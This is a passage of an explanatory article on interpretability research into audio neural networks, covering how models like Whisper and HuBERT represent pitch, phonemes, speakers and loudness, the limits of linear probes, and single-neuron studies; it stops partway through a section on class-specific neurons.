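# Human-recognisable features in audio and other learned representations: why they are often missing and what analysis has found

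## What would a human-recognisable basis for sound be?

Neural networks for audio tasks such as transcribing speech, compressing recordings or composing music turn each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers and compute everything else from those lists. A person who hears the same stretch might describe it as a high note, a cello, a cough or the vowel in "rug". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to work out how the two descriptions relate. Individual numbers rarely track one thing that a listener could name, which makes the lists harder to interpret. Much of the research aims to explain why this happens and to find other ways of reading the numbers.

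### From a waveform to activation vectors

A digital recording is a sequence of air-pressure values, or samples. For Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, one second of speech starts as 16,000 samples. Software cuts these into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each window to 80 numbers (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes the steps in this kind of reduction. A Fourier transform measures the window's energy at each frequency, overlapping triangular filters add up that energy within bands, and a logarithm compresses the range. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as listeners judge distances in pitch.

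The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. The second of speech is now 100 columns of 80 numbers. Each number measures the energy in one frequency band at one moment, but few of them match anything a listener would pick out. A single sung note puts energy into many bands at once, and changing the vowel on the same note moves energy among them.

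Two further layers then combine neighbouring columns and halve their number, leaving 50 frames a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. For each frame, every later layer of Whisper's encoder (the part that turns audio into internal numbers) computes an activation vector, which has 384 numbers in the smallest version and 1,280 in the largest. In the Small version, which has 768 numbers per frame, the second of speech becomes 38,400 numbers at each of 12 layers, more than twice as many as in the waveform. These layers also let each frame draw on the rest of the clip, so a frame's vector can carry information about sounds well outside its own 20 milliseconds.

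### The kinds of model

Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts. Self-supervised speech models learn without transcripts. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained a network that reduces the raw waveform to 20-millisecond frames, hides some stretches of them, and predicts which of 100 clusters each hidden frame belongs to. An automatic procedure forms these clusters beforehand by grouping similar frames. A second round of training uses 500 clusters, formed from the network's own activations. Nobody supplies a list of phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, such as the first sounds of "rug" and "mug". According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025), representations from these two kinds of model have almost entirely replaced spectrograms as the starting point for speech technology.

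Audio codecs compress sound. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) presents EnCodec, a codec with an encoder that produces a compact code, a quantiser that replaces each piece of the code with entries from fixed tables, and a decoder that rebuilds the waveform. For audio sampled 24,000 times a second, the encoder outputs 75 vectors, or latents, per second, and *EnCodecMAE* (2023) gives their size as 128 numbers each. Training rewards rebuilt sound that is close to the original and hard to tell from a real recording, so it favours representing words or instruments only where doing so helps meet those goals.

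Music generators such as MusicGen create new audio from a text description, usually on top of a codec. MusicGen's codec describes each second of music with 50 frames of four tokens, each token an entry from a table of 2,048, so the generator must predict 200 tokens per second of music (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*). The network that predicts them has between 300 million and 3.3 billion parameters, according to the original MusicGen paper, *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023). This network has its own activation vectors, separate from the codec's latents.

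Sound classifiers assign a recording to a category, and they can be very small. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) uses a network to sort three-second clips by genre or instrument. The network's last hidden layer represents each clip as a single vector of 32 numbers.

### Directions, neurons and features

An activation vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is defined by a set of weights, one for each coordinate, and the weighted sum of a point's coordinates gives how far it lies along that direction. A basis is a set of directions from which every vector can be built. The strict mathematical definition also forbids redundant directions, but writers on neural networks often relax this rule. The network's own coordinates are one of infinitely many bases.

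Whether those coordinates deserve special attention depends on the architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If only linear operations (weighted sums) act on a layer, someone could transform its coordinates with any invertible matrix, reverse the transformation in the next set of weights, and have a network that behaves identically even though every coordinate now means something else. This does not work when a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Such a layer has a privileged basis, and researchers reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates.

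Whisper has layers with and without a privileged basis. Sadov notes in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* that the residual stream, the running total that each block reads from and adds to, has no privileged basis by design. The middle of each block's feed-forward layer does have one, because the GELU function acts on each number there separately. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single coordinate responds to in the feed-forward layer, but in the residual stream the answer is largely arbitrary.

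"Feature" is the hardest of these words to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three meanings: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They hesitate over the second because a network might learn something real that nobody yet understands. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, go further and argue for defining features independently of human concepts. In the most neutral usage, a feature is a direction that represents one property of the input, whether or not that property has a name. A human-aligned basis is then a special case in which each direction represents one property that people recognise.

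A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties and monosemantic if it responds to only one. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. But neurons can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features.

### Pitch and loudness in two numbers

Imagine a layer with just two coordinates, and sounds that differ only in pitch and loudness, each measured on some arbitrary scale. In the convenient arrangement, a sound of pitch 3 and loudness 1 gives the vector (3, 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. Pitch runs along the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two coordinates, and loudness runs at right angles to it, along (0.71, −0.71). The same sound now gives:

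- first coordinate: (3 + 1) / √2 ≈ 2.83
- second coordinate: (3 − 1) / √2 ≈ 1.41

Neither number is the pitch or the loudness. A low, loud sound with pitch 1 and loudness 3 also has a first coordinate of 2.83, so anyone who watched that coordinate alone would see it respond equally to two quite different sounds. Yet the layer has lost nothing, since a weighted sum recovers each property exactly:

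- pitch: (2.83 + 1.41) / √2 = 3
- loudness: (2.83 − 1.41) / √2 = 1

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 45-degree rotation of this kind to illustrate that rotating the coordinate system can change whether a neuron looks polysemantic without changing the angles between the feature directions.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a network "has learned pitch" may mean any of four things, and the answer for the two-number layer is different for each.

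The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that something computed from the activations predicts pitch better than a guess made without them. The rotated layer easily meets this standard. The usual evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression fitted to frozen activations and tested on new recordings. Success shows that the information is present, but a linear probe can miss information that is there. Shi and colleagues describe a single number that stores two rare properties, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each, however rare they are, while a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly.

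The claim that the information lies along the network's own coordinates is much stronger, and the rotated layer does not satisfy it. The evidence has to come from individual neurons in a layer with a privileged basis. It has to show what makes each neuron respond, across its whole range of activation, and whether one neuron carries the property by itself. In the smallest Whisper model, Sadov examined a neuron whose strongest positive and strongest negative activations both fall on the sound "m", so looking only at the positive ones would be misleading.

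A third possibility is that a sparse method recovers pitch and loudness as separate directions without any labels. The best-known such method, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Whether this would work on the two-number layer depends on the sounds. If most of them have a value near zero on one property or the other, the points form a cross whose arms lie along the pitch and loudness axes, which makes the axes identifiable. If pitch and loudness vary independently, with the same bell-shaped spread, the points form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. No label-free method could then find the axes, although a probe could still read off both values. Evidence for recovery includes accurate reconstruction from few active directions. Stronger evidence is that the same directions appear when training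 is repeated from a different random state.

Finally, the directions may match human concepts. They do so by construction in the toy layer, but researchers have to check this in a trained network. A name that fits a feature's most striking examples is a hypothesis, which they can test by using the name to predict the feature's behaviour on other recordings. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) runs such a test. A language model that accepts audio proposes a label for each feature, and the label is then used to predict activations on held-out audio, with labels borrowed from other features as a control. Human listeners check a subset.

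A human concept may match a group of features even when it matches no single feature. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) studies networks for music and orders sparse features by how they change places when the music moves up or down in pitch. The ordered group can express a pitch-related concept that no single feature captures.

Any of these claims may be true of a network that doesn't use the property. To show that a network uses it, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing a feature (ablation) or strengthening it (steering), and check whether the output changes as predicted.

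### Why sound is a demanding case

Sounds add together, whereas an object in a photograph usually hides whatever is behind it. A cough during a sentence leaves the sentence audible, and both contribute energy to the same spectrogram columns. Hsu and colleagues list laughter, lip-smacking, engines, birdsong and sizzling food among the things that overlap with ordinary speech. One activation vector may therefore have to describe several sources at once, in which case no single label for that frame is right. Overlap is hard for current systems. In *PolyBench* (2026), a test of audio models on overlapping sounds, the best model answered 57.5% of the counting questions correctly. That score is for final answers, so the encoder may well have held the information and a later stage failed to use it.

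A frame is also very short. *Recognition of brief sounds in rapid serial auditory presentation* (Akça, Vuoskoski and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people identified vowels better than chance from 3 or 4 milliseconds of sound, and sung voices and instruments from 4 and 8 milliseconds respectively. In another experiment, the figure for everyday environmental sounds was about 50 milliseconds. But choosing better than chance among a few known options is a weak test of recognition. In the paper's own experiments, which played sounds in a rapid stream, recognition was worse at 30 milliseconds, although this effect disappeared after controlling for musical sophistication. A 20-millisecond frame is close to the limit of what people can recognise, so a researcher cannot find out what a feature responds to simply by listening to the frame.

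Single frames are too short to describe, so Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, join a feature's active frames into two-second clips and pass those to a captioning model. The clips are long enough to describe, but they are not continuous recordings, and the joins may add qualities of their own. Written text doesn't have this problem because it is already divided into words, whereas speech has no marked boundaries and its units vary in length, so a frame can easily span two phonemes.

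People can describe the same sound by its source (a woman's voice), its place in a language (the vowel of "rug") or its qualities (high, soft, breathy), and a basis that suits one of these descriptions may not suit the others. Qualities are the hardest to describe. There are few everyday words for timbre, which makes two instruments sound different at the same pitch and loudness, and Akça and colleagues cite evidence that listeners hold timbre in memory less well than things they can put into words, such as digits.

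Researchers fill the gap with measurements. Das and Hitzler call a clip "bright" when the centre of mass of its spectrum falls in the top quarter of their training data, and "rich" when its energy spreads widely across frequencies. They say these words stand in for relative acoustic behaviour and don't exactly measure what people perceive. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) relates sparse features to measured pitch, amplitude and timbre instead of adjectives. Both approaches can find only the properties that someone chose to measure. It takes a listening test to tell whether a feature that fits none of them is meaningless or tracks a quality that listeners hear clearly but have no word for.

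## Are pitch, speech sounds and speakers present in the representations at all?

Researchers have found nearly every property they have tested for in at least some layers of some models. However, several widely used models discard a recording's overall loudness, and probes recover the finer patterns of English intonation only poorly from one leading audio codec. Almost all of this evidence comes from probes, so its strength depends on how probes work.

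### How a linear probe works

A researcher first freezes a trained model, so that its weights can't change, then runs labelled recordings through it and saves the activations at one layer.

Recordings vary in length, but the probe needs one vector of fixed size for each example, so the researcher has to choose which frames the label describes. For a property of the whole clip, such as the speaker's accent, researchers usually average all the frames. For a speech sound, software lines up the transcript with the audio to find where the sound starts and ends. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) uses this method for groups of consonants such as the "st" in "test". A short group may cover five frames of 768 numbers each, which are averaged into a single vector of 768 numbers. Pasad averages only the middle third of each phoneme, because neighbouring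 sounds affect its edges. Pitch changes from moment to moment, so pitch probes usually treat each frame as a separate example.

The probe computes Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, W is a table of weights with one row per category, and b is a list of constants. The category with the highest result is the probe's answer. A probe that predicts a number, such as pitch, needs only one row in W, which is a single direction in activation space. Training adjusts only W and b. The researcher then tests the probe on recordings that were not used in training, and repeats the procedure for every layer.

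An accent probe can score well by recognising individual speakers if the same speakers appear in training and testing. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, avoid this problem in their pitch experiments by reserving 6 of 20 speakers for testing.

### Speakers, noise and accents in Whisper

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v3, averaging each clip's frames into one vector. The probes recovered the speaker's gender, background noise and accent, although Whisper's training includes no labels for any of them.

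The gender probe was trained on 2,000 clips of people reading audiobooks and tested on 500. Its accuracy was 55.5% at layer 0, barely better than guessing, and peaked at 94.6% at layer 25. A probe separating clean from noisy speech went from 58.4% at layer 0 to 90.0% at layer 27. The "noisy" recordings came from a part of the collection that covers challenging speech in general, so this probe may have picked up other difficulties besides noise.

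The accent probe classified clips as New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African or Indian English. It trained on 2,400 clips and scored 97.0% on 337 others at layer 22. This figure needs some caution because the paper's appendix, which lists accent results for seven layers but not layer 22, gives a best score of 82.5%, at layer 25. Layer 20 reaches 79.0%, and a jump of 18 points within two layers would be surprising. The appendix may have used a different test set, since every score for a single accent there is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 test clips per accent. Even the lower figures are far above the 25% expected from guessing.

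Accuracy rises with depth because later layers make information about gender easier to extract with a weighted sum. They can't add information about the recording, since each layer computes its numbers from the layer below. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) gives an extreme case from Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that takes in audio without a separate encoder. The paper scores its pitch probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The score is −0.02 at the embedding layer, where audio enters the network, and 0.93 at layer 4. The pitch is present in the sound from the start, but no single direction in the embedding layer tracks it.

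### Words and their meanings

Whisper's encoder also carries information about what words mean. Glazer and colleagues used a synthetic voice to record 50 terms in each of 11 categories, including fruits, tools, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Several pairs became separable around layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy reached 85.6% at the last layer. Some of this accuracy may come from sound, since countries were the easiest category to separate and many country names share endings such as "-ia" and "-land".

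A second experiment altered Whisper's activations instead of probing them. Glazer and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences, each containing a word that was unlikely in context but sounded like a likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper transcribed the likelier word in 153 of them. The researchers then reran those 153 sentences, replacing the activations of individual components with activations recorded from white noise. For 130 of them, disrupting some part of the encoder led Whisper to transcribe the spoken word correctly. If the encoder only passed on sound, disrupting it should have made transcription worse. Because the researchers tried many components on each sentence, the count is a poor measure of how large the effect is in any one component. But it is good evidence that the encoder's activations already reflect which words are likely.

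Recognising a word is easier than representing its meaning, and a probe could do it just by combining phoneme information. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) tests this explanation on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, another self-supervised speech model. It subtracts from each activation vector the part that phoneme labels predict, then probes what remains for word identity. Accuracy drops substantially but stays well above what guessing the most common word with the same number of phonemes would achieve. The result isn't conclusive because the subtraction leaves some phoneme information in the vectors.

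### Where the information peaks

Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed all 12 layers of each at many points during training. The table gives the best score for each property at the end of training and the layer that produced it. The score is R² for pitch in hertz and F1, a measure of classification accuracy, for the other properties. Both have a maximum of 1.

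| Property | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | 0.89 (layer 1) | 0.92 (layer 1) |
| Pitch, high or low for that speaker | 0.85 (layer 7) | 0.86 (layer 5) |
| Boundaries between phonemes | 0.76 (layer 4) | 0.79 (layer 1) |
| Which syllable carries the stress | 0.87 (layer 7) | 0.88 (layer 8) |
| Which of 38 phonemes | 0.76 (layer 9) | 0.83 (layer 8) |

Pitch in hertz is easiest to recover near the input and harder to recover in the middle layers, where HuBERT's score falls to about 0.69. For pitch relative to the speaker's own range, all layers of both models score between about 0.80 and 0.86. The middle layers seem to represent raw frequency less directly while keeping whether the voice is high or low for that speaker. Something similar may happen in Whisper. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) used linear regression to predict pitch in Mandarin speech from each encoder layer,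 and the correlation with measured pitch fell from 0.78 to 0.58 from layer 6 onward.

Phoneme identity takes the most training to appear. After 100 training steps, probes for phoneme identity scored only about 0.18 at the best layer, while probes for phoneme boundaries already scored 0.65 or more. These probes had a small hidden layer, so they were not strictly linear. When Tanibata and colleagues removed the hidden layer and repeated the phoneme test on HuBERT, the same HuBERT layers performed best.

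The layer where a property peaks depends heavily on what the model learns to predict. HuBERT trains one network to predict clusters of simple spectral measurements, then trains a new network from scratch to predict clusters taken from the first network's middle layer. After the same number of training steps, phoneme information peaks at layer 5 in the first network and at layer 9 in the second.

Pasad found a similar dependence on layer across a wider range of models, by measuring how strongly activations correlate with a property. Early layers correlate most with the spectrogram. In wav2vec 2.0, which learns to recover features from near its own input, phoneme and word information peaks in the middle layers and drops sharply in the top ones. HuBERT keeps phoneme information into its final layers. In Whisper, phoneme information peaks in an intermediate layer, but word information keeps rising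 to the last one, which makes sense for a model that has to produce text. Untrained networks of the same design showed no comparable pattern, so the architecture alone does not explain these results.

Information about speakers is harder to locate in particular layers. Tanibata and colleagues say earlier work found it mostly in the low layers of self-supervised models, but the gender probe on Whisper did best at layer 25 of 32. The contrast may be due to differences in training or in method, since identifying a particular speaker is a different task from identifying gender.

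### Echo, loudness and brightness

Most of these results concern speech. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026) looks at more general qualities of sound in CLAP, a model that learns to match recordings with written descriptions. CLAP turns a whole clip into one vector of 512 numbers. The researchers altered one property at a time in five datasets of white noise, single notes, speech and full music, then tried to recover that property from the vector.

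Linear probes predicted both reverberation and loudness well. R² was 0.67 to 0.95 for reverberation, measured as the time an echo takes to die away, and 0.76 to 0.99 for loudness. Because each probe is a single direction, Martel and colleagues could use cosine similarity to compare the directions learned from different datasets. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and random ones in this space would average about 0.035. The reverberation directions from speech and single notes had a similarity of 0.46, and those from the two music datasets had 0.86. For loudness, all pairs fell between 0.29 and 0.60. So there seems to be a partly shared direction for each property, but no single direction that works equally well for every kind of sound.

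CLAP places text in the same space as audio, so the researchers could also apply the speech-trained reverberation probe to written descriptions. It assigned about 0.8 seconds of echo to "slightly reverberant" and 1.8 to "highly reverberant", but less to "cathedral" than to "concert hall". The same test for loudness put the descriptions in no consistent order. The demonstration used only a handful of chosen phrases.

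The results for brightness, measured as the centre of mass of the spectrum, are harder to interpret. When the target was in hertz, the linear probe failed on four of the five datasets, while non-linear probes recovered it. When the researchers converted the target to semitones, a logarithmic scale, linear probes worked on most datasets. They conclude that brightness in hertz lies along a curve in CLAP's space. But a linear probe can score about 0 by always predicting the average, and this one scored below −1 on the three smallest datasets, which suggests that its training was incomplete. The probe learned in small steps, the targets ran into thousands of hertz, and the smallest datasets allowed the fewest steps. Solving the linear fit exactly, instead of training it gradually, would show whether a linear probe can recover brightness in hertz.

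The clearest case of missing information is loudness in some of the other models that Martel and colleagues tested. A linear probe recovered loudness from Whisper with an R² of 0.97, but no probe of any kind did better than guessing the average on wav2vec 2.0, the large version of the speech model WavLM, or the music model MERT. These three models rescale their signals to a standard level, so overall volume never reaches the later layers. Louder and softer moments within a clip may still be distinguishable.

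### Intonation and mixtures

Changing the pitch of "It's Marilyn" from falling to rising turns it from a statement into a question. A standard theory of American English intonation distinguishes eight pitch melodies at the end of a phrase. In earlier experiments, listeners and speakers reliably distinguished five groups of them. In *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) looked for these distinctions in Mimi, a codec that supplies the audio tokens for spoken dialogue systems. They used 4,656 recordings, nearly all of people imitating one of the eight melodies.

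Linear probes on Mimi's latents separated rising from falling melodies, and made other two-way distinctions, with accuracies of 0.74 to 0.89. Accuracy fell to 0.45 on the five groups and 0.31 on all eight melodies, where guessing would give about 0.13. Non-linear probes improved the five-group result by about a quarter. Vigneaux and Cole consider this far from human performance and suggest that current codecs have a fundamental limitation.

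The low scores have other possible explanations. Each label records the melody that a speaker was asked to imitate, but some imitations were closer to a different melody, so even a perfect probe would score below 1. The probe also used a weighted average of the frames in the final word. A melody depends on the order of its pitches, and averaging removes much of that order unless the codec has already encoded it in individual frames. A probe that processes the frames in sequence might do considerably better. Until someone tries one, the study shows only that fine intonation is hard to extract from Mimi, not that it is absent.

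A direction found with isolated sounds may not work when several sounds overlap. Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, built ten-second scenes from up to four synthetic sources, each with its own timbre, pitch, repetition rate and loudness. They added the same sources to two different scenes and compared the resulting changes in the scenes' vectors. Identical changes would score 1 and unrelated ones 0. Seven trained encoders scored between 0.26 and 0.41, so the effect of adding a sound depends a good deal on what else is playing.

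In a second test, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a scene's vector from the labels of its sources. The predictions closely matched the real vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.99. This suggests that the four properties account for most of each vector, although cosine similarity is also high if all of an encoder's vectors point roughly the same way. The two tests are consistent with the vectors containing the properties but not combining them by simple addition.

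### What a successful probe leaves open

Probe accuracy cannot show that a property lies along the network's own coordinates. Suppose that a matrix R turns the whole activation space, so that every vector h becomes Rh. A new probe with weights WR⁻¹ then gives

WR⁻¹(Rh) + b = Wh + b

which is exactly what the old probe gave, for every recording. A linear probe therefore scores the same before and after a rotation like the one in the two-number example of pitch and loudness. The 94.6% for gender is compatible with a single "gender neuron", with a pattern spread over all 1,280 coordinates, and with anything in between.

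A probe may also learn the labels itself instead of finding them in the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this and applied it to part-of-speech probes on the text model ELMo. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. Testing on new sentences doesn't catch this, because most of their words also occur in training. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

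A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have learned almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective. Small differences between layers in audio studies may be just as fragile.

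*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't contain the random labels. The labels depend only on the word's identity, so a representation that identifies words clearly may make the control task easy. No two frames of speech are identical, so speech researchers also have to decide whether to assign random labels by word, phoneme or speaker. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small networks trained on formal tasks, instead shuffles the labels between whole sequences. Its control probes did no better than guessing, while most real probes came close to 100%.

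A probe that passes such a check has found something in the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when given noise or music. Glazer and colleagues collected such cases and trained linear probes on Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, to tell speech from other sounds. The probes were right every time from layer 10 to layer 28, so Whisper wrote the sentences even though its activations distinguished speech from other sounds. Researchers have since reduced these false transcriptions by steering.

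Interventions like the "white lice" experiment can show whether a model uses a property, but deleting only the direction a probe found is a weak test. If the output stays the same, the model may still be using information about the property from other directions. Researchers can check whether any of that information remains by fitting a new probe after the deletion.

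## Do single neurons in audio networks respond to recognisable sounds?

Some single neurons in audio networks do respond to recognisable sounds. In one layer of the smallest Whisper model, most of the neurons that people have checked by listening respond to speech sounds that can be named, although many respond to several similar sounds. For music, emotions and everyday noises, most of the evidence is about groups of neurons, and it is weaker than the published counts suggest.

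### Speech sounds in Whisper

Researchers found selective units in audio models well before Whisper. According to *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), Nagamine and colleagues reported in 2015 that single units in a phoneme recogniser were selective for phonetic features. *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics* (2017) describes a unit that seemed to separate men's voices from women's. Its strongest positive responses were all to vowels spoken by men, and 23 of its 25 strongest negative responses were to vowels spoken by women.

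In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), Ellena Reid ran 10,000 two-second clips through the smallest Whisper model and found the clips that activated each neuron most. Reid then turned up the volume around the moment of peak activation so a listener could hear what the neuron was responding to.

Reid published labels for the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the third of the encoder's four blocks. Because these are the first 50, they are unlikely to have been chosen as the most striking cases. Reid named 37 of them after speech sounds, such as "m", "p" or "th", labelled two "noise" and one "microphone turning on", and found no label for the other ten. Three neurons have the label "w", and some labels cover several sounds, such as "b/d" or "vowels".

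Some neurons looked more selective than they are when judged only by the clips that activated them most strongly. Reid listened to clips from across the activation range and found that neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". Reid calls these neurons polysemantic, but speakers make each neuron's sounds in similar ways, so these neurons are milder cases than one that responds to unrelated things.

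Sadov, who replicated this work with support from Mozilla, found that the strongest activations of the first 50 neurons matched Reid's table. Sadov was less troubled by neuron 1, since all the sounds it responds to resemble "j", and its activation might reflect how close a sound is to "j". However, neuron 0 responds to "m" at both its positive and negative extremes, and neuron 1's positive peaks often have negative values on either side. Both patterns seemed to Sadov to count against a simple link between one neuron and one sound.

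The shape of the GELU function may explain both patterns. Its output is close to zero for very negative inputs, dips to about −0.17 for inputs near −0.75, and then rises. If a neuron's input climbs from a very negative value to a high peak and falls back, its output passes through the dip twice, once at each edge of the sound. Sadov found values between −0.17 and −0.15 on either side of strong peaks, as this explanation predicts. Checking GELU's inputs as well as its outputs would show whether it is right.

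Sadov's notes to the accompanying code, *FREUD*, describe another neuron that activates at pauses where a transcript would have a comma. Reid named neuron 38 "microphone turning on", but the notes suggest that it responds most at the start of an exclamation. Neither interpretation has been tested on new recordings.

Reid used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and did not expect its single coordinates to make sense for that reason. Sadov examined single coordinates and found none that were comprehensible. Some were odd, such as one that alternates between high and low values on a scale of about 0.7 seconds. The results also depend on layer depth. In a reply on the LessWrong version of the 2023 post, Reid reports finding no "listenable" features in the first two encoder layers, and guesses that neurons there respond to frequency patterns rather than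 recognisable sounds.

Some neurons in Whisper's decoder seem to respond to meaning. The ten clips that most activated one neuron in the decoder's first block included "cheese", "this salad" and "I've been eating". Another neuron's top clips were mostly about numbers, but one was transcribed as "Amen Perth".

### Naming neurons automatically

Listening to clips is too slow a way to label tens of thousands of neurons, so *AND* (2024), short for Audio Network Dissection, automates the process. A captioning model describes each clip in a test collection. For each neuron, a language model then summarises what the descriptions of the clips that activate it most have in common. The method either matches that summary to a concept from a fixed list or extracts open-ended descriptive words from it.

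Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for a known class, so its description can be compared with the correct name. The paper also reports human ratings of the descriptions and an attempt to make a network forget a concept by removing the neurons associated with it.

*AND* concludes that audio networks tell sounds apart more by combining basic acoustic properties than by using abstract concepts. It also concludes that the type of training affects how interpretable their neurons are. Supervised training gradually narrows what neurons respond to, while self-supervised training makes them more polysemantic.

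The second conclusion depends on captions of only the five clips that activate a neuron most. Reid's examples show that a neuron's strongest responses can hide the variety in its weaker ones. Captions can also make a neuron's responses seem more varied than they are. A neuron that responds to a pure, steady, high tone might have a flute, a kettle and a smoke alarm among its top clips. A captioner that names sources would describe three unrelated things, although a listener would immediately hear the tone they share.

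Das and Hitzler avoid this problem by describing neurons with acoustic tags instead of sources. For each of the 32 neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer, a program searches for the combination of tags that best separates clips with strong activations from clips with weak ones. For one neuron in the genre classifier, it found "bright and not rich". A description passed the first check if at least half of the new clips that fitted it activated the neuron strongly. Das and Hitzler then ran a statistical test on further clips.

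Seven of 32 neurons passed both checks in the genre classifier and nine of 32 in the instrument classifier. Each trigger percentage came from only ten clips, so a few passes or failures could be luck. One description that fitted seven of its ten clips showed no significant effect in the second test. The success rate was low even though the conditions were favourable. The tags were made from the same 57 measurements, such as average loudness and spectral centre, that the classifier took as input.

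### An entropy score for class-specific neurons

The clips that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about how often it responds to other sounds. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) measured how often each neuron is active for each class in a labelled dataset. They studied M2D, a self-supervised model of general audio, and compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch with the labels of AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds.

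Some evidence already suggested that networks develop units for categories outside their training. In *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2024), a network trained to detect natural sounds had music-selective units even when it had not learned about music.

Kawamura and colleagues adapted a score that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, had developed for text models. Let P(c) be the proportion of clips in class c for which a neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each proportion by their total gives shares that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

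p(c) = P(c) / Σ P(c′)

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

A low H means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few classes. Suppose there are four classes, and a neuron is active for 90% of dog clips, 10% of cough clips and no clips of rain or wind. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.33. If the neuron were equally active for all four, H would be 1.39. A neuron active for only 9% of dog clips and 1% of cough clips also scores 0.33, because the division removes differences in overall activity.

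Three filters turn the scores into a list of "class-specific" neurons:

1. Discard the 5% of neurons that are least active.
2. Keep those with the lowest entropy, using a cut-off of 1% for most datasets and 2% for the two collections of everyday sounds.
3. Keep those in the top 5% for activation probability in a particular class.

The network has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. The table gives the mean number of neurons per class and the share of classes with at least one neuron, which Kawamura and colleagues call coverage.

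| Dataset | Neurons per class, self-supervised | Neurons per class, supervised | Coverage, self-supervised | Coverage, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxForge (languages) | 199.2 | 106.7 | 100% | 100% |
| CREMA-D (acted emotions) | 172.0 | 98.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Surge (synthesiser notes) | 164.9 | 81.7 | 100% | 100% |
| NSynth (synthesiser notes) | 98.5 | 49.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GTZAN (music genres) | 70.2 | 48.1 | 100% | 75% |
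| GISE-51 (everyday sounds) | 42.3 | 23.4 | 100% | 80% |
| ESC-50 (everyday sounds) | 37.9 | 24.7 | 98% | 94% |
| VoxCeleb1 (speakers) | 28.7 | 8.4 | 100% | 49% |
| Average | 101.7 | 55.2 | 100% | 87% |

Kawamura and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training produces a comprehensive set of neurons for categories the model was never taught, and that this probably explains why the model generalises well.

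### Coughs, dogs, trains and wind

The overlaps between these sets of neurons are more informative than the sizes of the sets. Kawamura and colleagues measured the overlap between two classes by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either.

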